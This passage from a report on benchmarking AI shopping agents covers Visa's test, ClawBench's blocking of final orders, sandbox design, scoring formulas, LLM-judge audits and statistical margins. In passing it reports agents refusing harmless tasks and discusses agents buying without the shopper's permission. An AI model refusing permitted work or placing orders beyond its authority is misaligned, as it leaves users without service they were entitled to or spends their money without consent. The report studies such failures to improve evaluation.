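Only three runs separate first place from third, so the order at the top could easily change in a repeat. Even the eight-run gap between first and sixth is near the limit of what chance could produce. The gap between first and last is far too large for chance to explain.

The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Visa presents this as a benefit of uncovering more requirements, but its pass rule already requires the agent to uncover all of them, so part of the link comes from the rule itself. Results also varied between attempts, and a model passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time.

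*Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026) reported slightly different results from Visa's announcement in Taiwan a week later, with a pass rate of 56.6% and purchases in 53% of the failed runs. The highest score, the lowest score and the number of models were the same. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion, but Visa should explain them.

Visa sells payment services for shopping agents, and its announcement presents these services as a way to deal with the lack of trust in such agents. It therefore has a commercial interest in finding that agents are promising but unreliable. This doesn't make the results wrong, and visitors to Visa's website can watch replays and try the test themselves, which makes errors easier to spot.

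The test used simulated scenarios rather than live shops, and Visa plans to add checkout, payment and order placement later. The results cover finding out what a customer needs and deciding whether to buy, but they can't show whether an agent would complete an order in a real shop.

### Stopping a real order at the last moment

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, did send agents to real websites. Their 153 tasks on 144 sites include purchases, bookings and job applications. The difficulty with such a test is that a successful run places a real order, so they block the last step:

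1. A person completes the task and identifies the message to the site's server that would place the order.
2. The agent works on the live site, filling in the same forms that a customer would.
3. When the agent sends the final message, a browser extension records its contents and blocks it.
4. An LLM judge compares the agent's run and the blocked message with the person's.

The blocked message might contain an order for the jacket in size S, even if the agent had told the woman it was ordering size M. The extension stopped the right message in all 153 human runs. It blocks only that one message, so the researchers left out tasks with other irreversible steps and tasks that required a code sent to a phone.

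Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate of the eight models, at 33.3%. Qwen 3.5 reached 26.1%, and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. All are older than the leading models of December 2026, and the scores cover much more than shopping. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, which could have inflated its score, but human reviewers passed slightly more of its runs (34.6%). Tasks cost an average of $7.51 each with this model, or about $1,150 for one pass through the benchmark.

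Some agents failed because sites blocked them as bots, and others because the model refused a harmless task. Others filled in everything but stopped before the final action. Zhang and colleagues count that as a failure, which makes sense when the user has asked for a completed order. But by the permission study's standard, stopping could be right if the jacket turned out to be a final sale. A live test should state in each task whether the agent has permission to submit the order, and include some tasks where it should stop and ask.

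### Live shops and sandboxes

A sandbox is a closed copy or simulation of a shop in which no real order can go through. It has the same strengths as a frozen catalogue, and these also apply to the purchase step.

| What the tester wants to examine | Live shop | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout forms | Real forms, logins and error messages | Only the forms that the builder has made |
| Stock | Products can sell out during a run | The builder controls when a product sells out |
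| Blocked agents | Shows which shops turn the agent away | No blocking unless the builder adds it |
| Prices | Can change between runs, or within one | The same in every run, or changed on cue |
| Repeatability | Two agents may face different conditions | Every agent faces the same conditions |
| Right answer | The tester has to check it again for each run | Known in advance |

*Agentic Commerce World* (2026) describes a sandbox with agents on both sides of the sale. In one example, a buyer's agent may spend at most $100 on a grinder, the seller's agent may not accept less than $90, and neither has access to the other's limit. Any price from $90 to $100 respects both limits, so a program can grade the result. The sandbox also checks whether each agent has authority to act before a purchase takes effect, and a tester can count the attempts it blocks. But authority to spend $100 doesn't show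 that the buyer would have wanted the agent to buy this grinder without asking, so the test still needs human answers like those in the permission study.

A different problem in live shops is that the agent may be unable to tell whether it has permission to buy. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent programs to 330 online shops, and the programs could determine the full price, with all charges, at only 18. If the woman allows automatic purchases up to $80 in total, an agent looking at a $76 jacket often can't know whether delivery will take the total over the limit until it reaches the checkout. A rule that treats going to the checkout as overreach would penalise the agent for finding out, so the agent should be allowed to go that far, provided it stops before paying.

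A sandbox is better for testing what happens next, because the builder can change the total at checkout. Suppose the woman has approved the jacket at $76. In one run the checkout adds $3 for delivery, and in another it adds $8. At $84 the total is over her $80 limit, so the agent has to ask her again. At $79 it is within her limit but above the amount she approved. The task's author has to decide beforehand whether her approval covers only the exact price or anything up to $80, and should make that clear to the agent in the opening message.

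For the live part of the test, a person should attempt each task in an ordinary browser on the same day as the agent. If the person can't finish, for example because the item has sold out, the tester should exclude the run because it doesn't measure the agent's performance. If the person succeeds but the site blocks the agent, the tester should keep the run and count it as a blocked visit.

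## Scoring the conversation and checking the grader

After deciding which runs count, the tester scores those runs. The formula can change which model scores highest, even when the purchases are the same.

### Three scores for one purchase

Suppose the answer key for the rain jacket lists three attributes (waterproof, hooded and packable), two options (navy and size M) and the $80 limit. In ShopSimulator, Wang and colleagues score each purchase in three ways. One of these, the additive score, comes from WebShop.

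additive score = *c* × (*a* + *o* + *p*) / (*A* + *O* + 1)

multiplicative score = *c* × (*a*/*A*) × (*o*/*O*) × *p*

full success = 1 if everything matches, otherwise 0

Here *A* and *O* are the numbers of attributes and options the shopper wants, and *a* and *o* are how many of them the purchase has. *p* is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it isn't. *c* is 1 for the right kind of product and lower for the wrong kind.

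| What is wrong with the jacket | Additive | Multiplicative | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It has no hood | 5/6 = 0.83 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0 |
| It is size S | 5/6 = 0.83 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0 |
| It costs $84 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| The seller is a counterfeiter | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The additive score is the same for a missing hood and a wrong size, although the woman might keep a jacket without a hood and has no use for one that doesn't fit. The multiplicative score separates the two faults, but only because the key lists three attributes and two options. If she hadn't specified a colour, size would be the only option and a wrong size would score 0. A missing hood also counts as a failure under full success, so a builder who has classed the hood as a soft preference should leave it out of the success condition and report it separately.

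The counterfeit jacket gets full marks because none of the terms covers the seller. Adding "authentic" to the attributes might not help, because if ShopSimulator's program doesn't find an attribute in the product's list, it looks in the title and description, which the seller wrote. "Authentic" is one of the listed attributes of the badminton shoes in the published example. A safer method is to record each seller's authorisation status in a field that sellers can't edit, and fail any purchase from an unauthorised seller.

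The category term *c* is also lenient. It stays at 1 if the word overlap between the two products' titles is above 0.2, so a packable navy rain jacket for dogs might well count as the right kind of product.

The choice of score affects real comparisons. These are the results of two 2025 models on ShopSimulator's multi-turn tasks without a profile:

| Model | Additive | Multiplicative | Full success |
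|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.7 | 25.9 | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.1 | 12.7 | 10.0% |

The small Qwen model has a slightly higher additive score than GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 bought a fully matching product more than twice as often, which matters more to a paying shopper. The order of the top models also depends on the measure. Averaged over all four settings, Claude 4 Sonnet beat GPT-5 on the additive score (61.5 to 59.5), but GPT-5 had slightly more full successes (32.7% to 31.5%).

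Partial credit is still useful for training, because a model that almost never succeeds learns little from a score that is almost always 0. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each partial score as the reward. They report that the multiplicative reward worked better throughout, but its full success rate was two to five points higher in three settings and level in the fourth (28.3% against 28.4%).

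The separate terms also help diagnose an agent's weaknesses. On single-turn tasks, the best-trained version of Qwen3-8B kept to the price limit 86% of the time and matched 68% of attributes but only 47% of options. WebShop's agents were also weakest on options in 2022.

### Scoring by rubric item

EComAgentBench uses a list of rubric items instead of the formula. A product passes if it is the exact target or meets every item on the list. Du and colleagues report the share of items met alongside the success rate, and the two figures can differ widely.

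GPT-5.4 met 81% of items but succeeded on only 47% of tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have succeeded on only 12%. A successful task has essentially no missed items, so the misses fall in the other 53% of tasks, where GPT-5.4 missed about 36% of the items on average. A typical failure was therefore a product with three or four things wrong.

Because unfinished episodes meet no items, dividing by the share of finished episodes gives a rough picture of the products that each agent did recommend:

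| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Items met, all episodes | 81.0% | 76.6% |
| Episodes finished | 99.4% | 84.6% |
| Items met, finished episodes | about 81% | about 91% |
| Success, all episodes | 47.0% | 57.1% |
| Success, finished episodes | about 47% | about 67% |

Claude's recommendations were clearly better, and it fell behind on items only because it ran out of steps more often. The comparison probably overstates its advantage somewhat, since the tasks it didn't finish were presumably harder than average. These results would give a shop a reason to raise the step limit, which the 76.6% alone would not.

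Weighting every item equally can also mislead, because an easy item, such as requiring the words "Wireless Charger" in the title, raises every agent's score without distinguishing between them. A builder can measure the effect by scoring a program that always recommends the first search result. If that program meets 60% of the items, an agent that meets 81% is only 21 points better.

### Expert rubrics for advice

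Some shopping conversations have no right product. If the woman asks whether she needs a rain jacket or an insulated coat, a good answer depends on the explanation and the follow-up advice. Shopping Reasoning Bench, from June 2026, is the largest attempt to grade such answers. Its experts wrote separate items for every turn and marked 85% of them as required and the rest as optional. Fan and colleagues give a required item a weight of 5 and an optional item a weight of 1:

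weighted pass rate = sum of weights of passed items / sum of all weights

Suppose a turn about the rain jacket has four required items, including the right size, and two optional ones, such as a comparison with a cheaper jacket. A plain reply that meets all four required items but neither optional one scores 20/22, or 0.91. A detailed reply that recommends the wrong size but meets everything else still scores a respectable 17/22, or 0.77, even though she couldn't wear the jacket. The weights suit advice, where one weak point rarely ruins the whole answer, but they penalise errors too lightly for a purchase.

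Fan and colleagues average the turns within each conversation, then average the conversations. The 232 single-turn tasks contain 8% of the items but make up 44% of the overall score, so an item in a typical single-turn task counts about ten times as much as one in a typical multi-turn task. This weighting isn't wrong, but the multi-turn score alone is more useful to anyone interested in long conversations. Fan and colleagues found that on multi-turn tasks, every model's pass rate was 13 to 29 percentage points lower for optional items than for required ones.

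The benchmark also has a hard subset of 108 tasks, on which the nine tested models averaged below 60%. The subset is useful for tracking progress, but it puts those nine models at a disadvantage because their failures determined which tasks were included. A new model of equal ability would probably score slightly higher.

In CARTBench, Dai and colleagues score required and optional items separately. They report one pass rate for required behaviour, one for high-quality advice and one for safety, so a useful comparison can't make up for an invented product feature. Their judge can also mark an item as unresolved, so they define a measure of the share of items the judge could decide. Without it, a judge could raise a model's pass rate by leaving difficult items undecided, without readers noticing.

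Even a long list of rubric items can miss a problem with the recommendation as a whole. Among replies that passed every settled check on the shopper's needs and on product evidence, Dai and colleagues estimated that 13% still failed a check on whether the plan would work (95% interval, 8% to 18%). For example, a reply might accurately describe a jacket and a zip-in lining that each suit the shopper, but the lining might not fit the jacket. A rubric for several products needs at least one item about how they work together.

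### What each kind of score rewards wrongly

Outcome scores evaluate the product, process scores evaluate the agent's conduct, and expert rubrics evaluate the advice. An agent can score well on any one of these and still serve the shopper badly.

| Kind of score | What it can reward wrongly |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A lucky choice, or the right jacket bought without permission |
| Process | A careful conversation that ends with the wrong jacket |
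| Expert rubric | A thorough reply with one error that makes the jacket useless |

RealWorldShop's session score is an average of five qualities, so an agent that asks excellent questions but forgets all the answers can get the same score as one that is mediocre at both asking and remembering. The average also doesn't reliably predict whether a session succeeds. In results from Yang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B both had an average session score of 0.70, but Gemini succeeded in 38% of sessions and Qwen in 55%.

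A process score can even discourage good conduct. *ShopX* (2026), which presents a model built for shopping agents, includes turn efficiency in its process score:

turn efficiency = max(0, (5 − *t*)/4) × 100

Here *t* is the number of turns. A one-turn conversation scores 100, a two-turn conversation 75, and one with five or more turns 0. The agent in the jacket example needs a second turn to learn about colour, packing and the seller, so it loses 25 points on this component, while an agent that guesses loses none. Other components may outweigh the loss, but it is still wrong to penalise a question that the task requires. Counting only unnecessary turns would avoid this.

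For an agent that buys things, the main score should be whether it meets every hard constraint, including having permission to buy. Process scores can help explain failures and identify lucky successes. For an agent that only gives advice, an expert rubric is a better main score, as long as certain errors, such as a wrong size or an invented feature, fail the reply outright.

### How to audit an LLM judge

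Most of these scores depend on an LLM judge, which can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance passes something that should fail, and a false rejection fails something that should pass. If *s* is the agent's true success rate, *f* the share of failures that the judge accepts and *r* the share of successes that it rejects, then:

measured success = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

Suppose the judge accepts 10% of unsuitable jackets and never rejects a suitable one. An agent with a true success rate of 20% will appear to have 28%, and one with 80% will appear to have 82%. False acceptance therefore helps weak agents most and makes the gap between agents look smaller. If the tester knows both error rates, a correction is simple:

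*s* = (measured success − *f*) / (1 − *r* − *f*)

This works only if the judge makes mistakes equally often for every agent. A judge that prefers fluent writing would break that assumption.

A tester can estimate the judge's error rates by giving it cases with known answers. The near-miss jackets from the constraint tests are well suited to measuring false acceptance because each fails exactly one requirement. To measure false rejection, the tester needs several jackets that meet every requirement, not just the target jacket. The tester can also present the same jacket in a plain reply and a persuasive one to check whether the writing changes the verdict.

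Known cases are tidier than real conversations, so people should also grade a sample of real episodes, without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least two people should grade each episode, because how often they agree shows how clear the question is. If two careful people agree on only 80% of episodes, a judge that agrees with one of them 80% of the time may be doing as well as anyone could.

Raw agreement can look high by chance when nearly every episode has the same result. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

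κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person agree on 90% of sessions. If each passes 70% of them, chance would produce 58% agreement, and κ is 0.76. If each passes 95%, chance would produce 90.5%, and κ is slightly below zero. The judge's verdicts then don't help predict which sessions the person would fail, despite the 90% agreement. For marks from 0 to 2, testers often use a weighted κ that counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point one.

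A tester can also run several judges from different companies. This takes little effort and quickly reveals verdicts that depend on one model's biases. But models can share a mistake, for example if they all accept "waterproof" in a product title as proof, so agreement between judges can't replace human grading.

At list prices, Dai and colleagues spent about $8 to $9 judging each model's 169 replies. For five of the seven commercial models, that was more than it cost to produce the replies.

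### What the published audits found

| Benchmark | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EComAgentBench | 1,755 episodes in which the agent found the target | Judge wrongly failed an item in 4 |
| EComAgentBench | 17 other products that the judge had accepted | No errors |
| RealWorldShop | 150 sessions graded by people | Agreement of 88% to 97%, coefficients of 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Shopping Companion | Five LLM judges | Consistency of 0.95 |
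| Shopping Companion | 200 samples graded by eight people | Agreement of 0.95 between judge and human consensus |
| CARTBench | 13,280 verdicts reviewed by one expert | Agreement of 99.69% |

These figures measure different things, so the highest doesn't necessarily belong to the best judge.

EComAgentBench checks its judge for false rejections by using the target product, which meets every item by design. If an agent recommends the target and the judge fails it on any item, the judge must be wrong. This happened at most once per model. Such errors don't change whether the agent succeeds, because finding the exact target counts as success whatever the judge decides.

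The judge can wrongly accept a recommendation only when the agent recommends another product. It accepted 83 such recommendations across the seven models. Du and colleagues rechecked all 17 from GPT-5.4 and found them all suitable. With only 17 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 16%, and the other models' cases might differ. But even if all 83 were wrong, average accuracy would fall by only 1.8 points, so the main results hardly depend on the judge.

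The audit can't detect suitable alternatives that the judge rejected. The 28 failed review checks that had evidence in the agent's favour suggest that some good products may have received no credit. A tester could find out by having people check a sample of rejected products that failed only one item.

RealWorldShop depends on its judge much more, because GPT-5.5 gives every mark and decides whether the session succeeded. Agreement with people was good, but on the least reliable measure the judge still differed from them in about 18 of 150 sessions (12%). The coefficients don't show whether those differences favoured particular agents. If Yang and colleagues drew the sessions evenly from the 12 systems in their main comparison, each system had only 12 or 13, which is too few to detect a moderate bias. They warn that fluency and style may affect comparisons between model families, which matters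 here because the winning model, GPT-5, is from the same family as the judge. A second judge from another company would be the obvious check.

For Shopping Companion, the judge had to decide whether a recommendation had the right number of products, met the shopper's needs, matched the old preferences and stayed within budget. Yu and colleagues report agreement of 0.895 among the eight people and 0.950 between the judge and their consensus. The judge seems to be about as reliable as one careful annotator. The second figure can be higher without the judge being better than a person, because a consensus cancels out individual slips. If each person is right 94% of the time on a yes-or-no question, two of them will agree about 89% of the time. The consensus of eight will nearly always be right, so one person will agree with it about 94% of the time.

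CARTBench has the highest agreement between judge and expert, with 41 differences in 13,280 verdicts. Dai and colleagues describe the expert's review as independent and blinded, but the expert was reviewing verdicts that the judge had already reached. If the judge's label was visible, the expert may have accepted it in borderline cases. Only one expert reviewed the verdicts, so we also can't know how often a second would have disagreed. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was one of the ten models tested. The expert's review reduces the risk that it favoured itself, but a judge from outside the ten would have removed that risk.

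### How much a score can vary by chance

Even with a perfect judge, a different set of tasks would have produced a different score. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.1% on EComAgentBench's 662 tasks, with a margin of error of about 3.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4 scored 47.0% and Kimi K2.6 scored 46.4%, a difference of four tasks, which is too small to show which of the two is better. Claude's ten-point lead over both is too large to be due to chance.

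Margins are widest near 50%, where they depend on the number of tasks as follows:

| Tasks | Example | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | ShoppingComp's safety questions | 14 points |
| 200 | Shopping Companion's test set | 7 points |
| 662 | EComAgentBench | 4 points |
| 1,459 | ShopSimulator's tasks without a profile | 3 points |

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the tester can get a more precise comparison by looking only at tasks where their results differ. If *b* tasks go to one agent alone and *c* tasks to the other alone, the margin on the difference is approximately:

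margin = 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*)/*n*

Suppose GPT-5.4 solved 100 tasks that Kimi K2.6 failed, and Kimi K2.6 solved 96 that GPT-5.4 failed. The margin of error would be 4.1 points, compared with 5.4 if they had attempted separate sets of tasks. GPT-5.4's lead of 0.6 points would still be too small to show that it is better. Benchmark developers should publish results for each task so that others can calculate this margin.

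One wrong product fails several rubric items at once, so having many items adds less precision than it seems to. EComAgentBench has 6,645 items, and treating them as independent would give GPT-5.4's 81% a margin of error of 0.9 points. Allowing for the difference between successful and failed tasks alone raises the margin to 1.4 points, and the variation among failed tasks would raise it further. The tester should calculate the margin from the scores of whole tasks.

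Repeating a test reduces only part of the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues ran every RealWorldShop session five times, with 100 sessions for each type of shopping situation, and reported only the averages. For an agent with a 50% success rate on one type, the margin of error is about 4 points if every run independently has an even chance of success, but about 10 points if each session always ends the same way, because the extra runs then add no information. The true margin is somewhere in between, so small differences between types may not be real.

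Dai and colleagues ran CARTBench three times and reported the spread between runs. On high-quality advice, Claude Opus 5 averaged 39.8% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 36.3% with a standard deviation of 7.8. DeepSeek could easily have come first in a single run. The safety scores need even more caution, because the published percentages suggest there were only 15 safety items. GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score is encouraging, but a single failure would have lowered its score for that run by almost 7 points.

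### Success every time

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent is dependable. If two agents both succeed in 60% of runs, one may always solve the same 60% of tasks, while the other has a 60% chance on every task. A shop could give the first agent only the kinds of request it handles well, but the second could fail on any request.

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, introduced a measure for this in 2024. It is called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), and it estimates the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is:

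pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With three successes in five runs, both runs succeed in three of the 10 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 0.30. Squaring the success rate would give 0.36, but with so few runs that method gives slightly too high an estimate on average. The benchmark's score is the average pass^*k* over all tasks.

Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. In the same example, pass@2 is 0.90, because only one of the ten pairs of runs contains two failures. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep the best, but a shopper who has authorised one purchase gets only one attempt.

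In Visa's shopping experiment, models passed 57.2% of runs but passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. If each run had independently had a 57.2% chance of passing, the second figure would have been 19%. It was higher because pass rates varied widely across models and scenarios. EComAgentBench has no comparable figure because Du and colleagues ran each model only once per task.

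### What a report should state

A reader needs the following information to interpret a shopping agent's score:

- **Agent:** the exact model and date, its reasoning setting, its instructions, and its limits on steps and questions.
- **Tasks:** their number and source, the date of the catalogue, and every run the tester excluded, with the reason.
- **Shopper:** the script, or the model and its disclosure rule.
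- **Success:** the full formula, including whether other suitable products count, whether soft preferences count and whether the seller matters.
- **Results:** the success rate with its margin of error, the number of runs per task, and pass^k if there was more than one.
- **Failures:** separate counts for wrong products, purchases without permission, unfinished episodes, shoppers who left and blocked visits.
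- **Judge:** the model and prompt, its false acceptances and false rejections, and how well people agreed with it and with each other.
- **Conflicts:** any tested model that also wrote tasks, played the shopper or judged the results.
- **Cost:** the money and time per episode, and how many messages the shopper had to answer.
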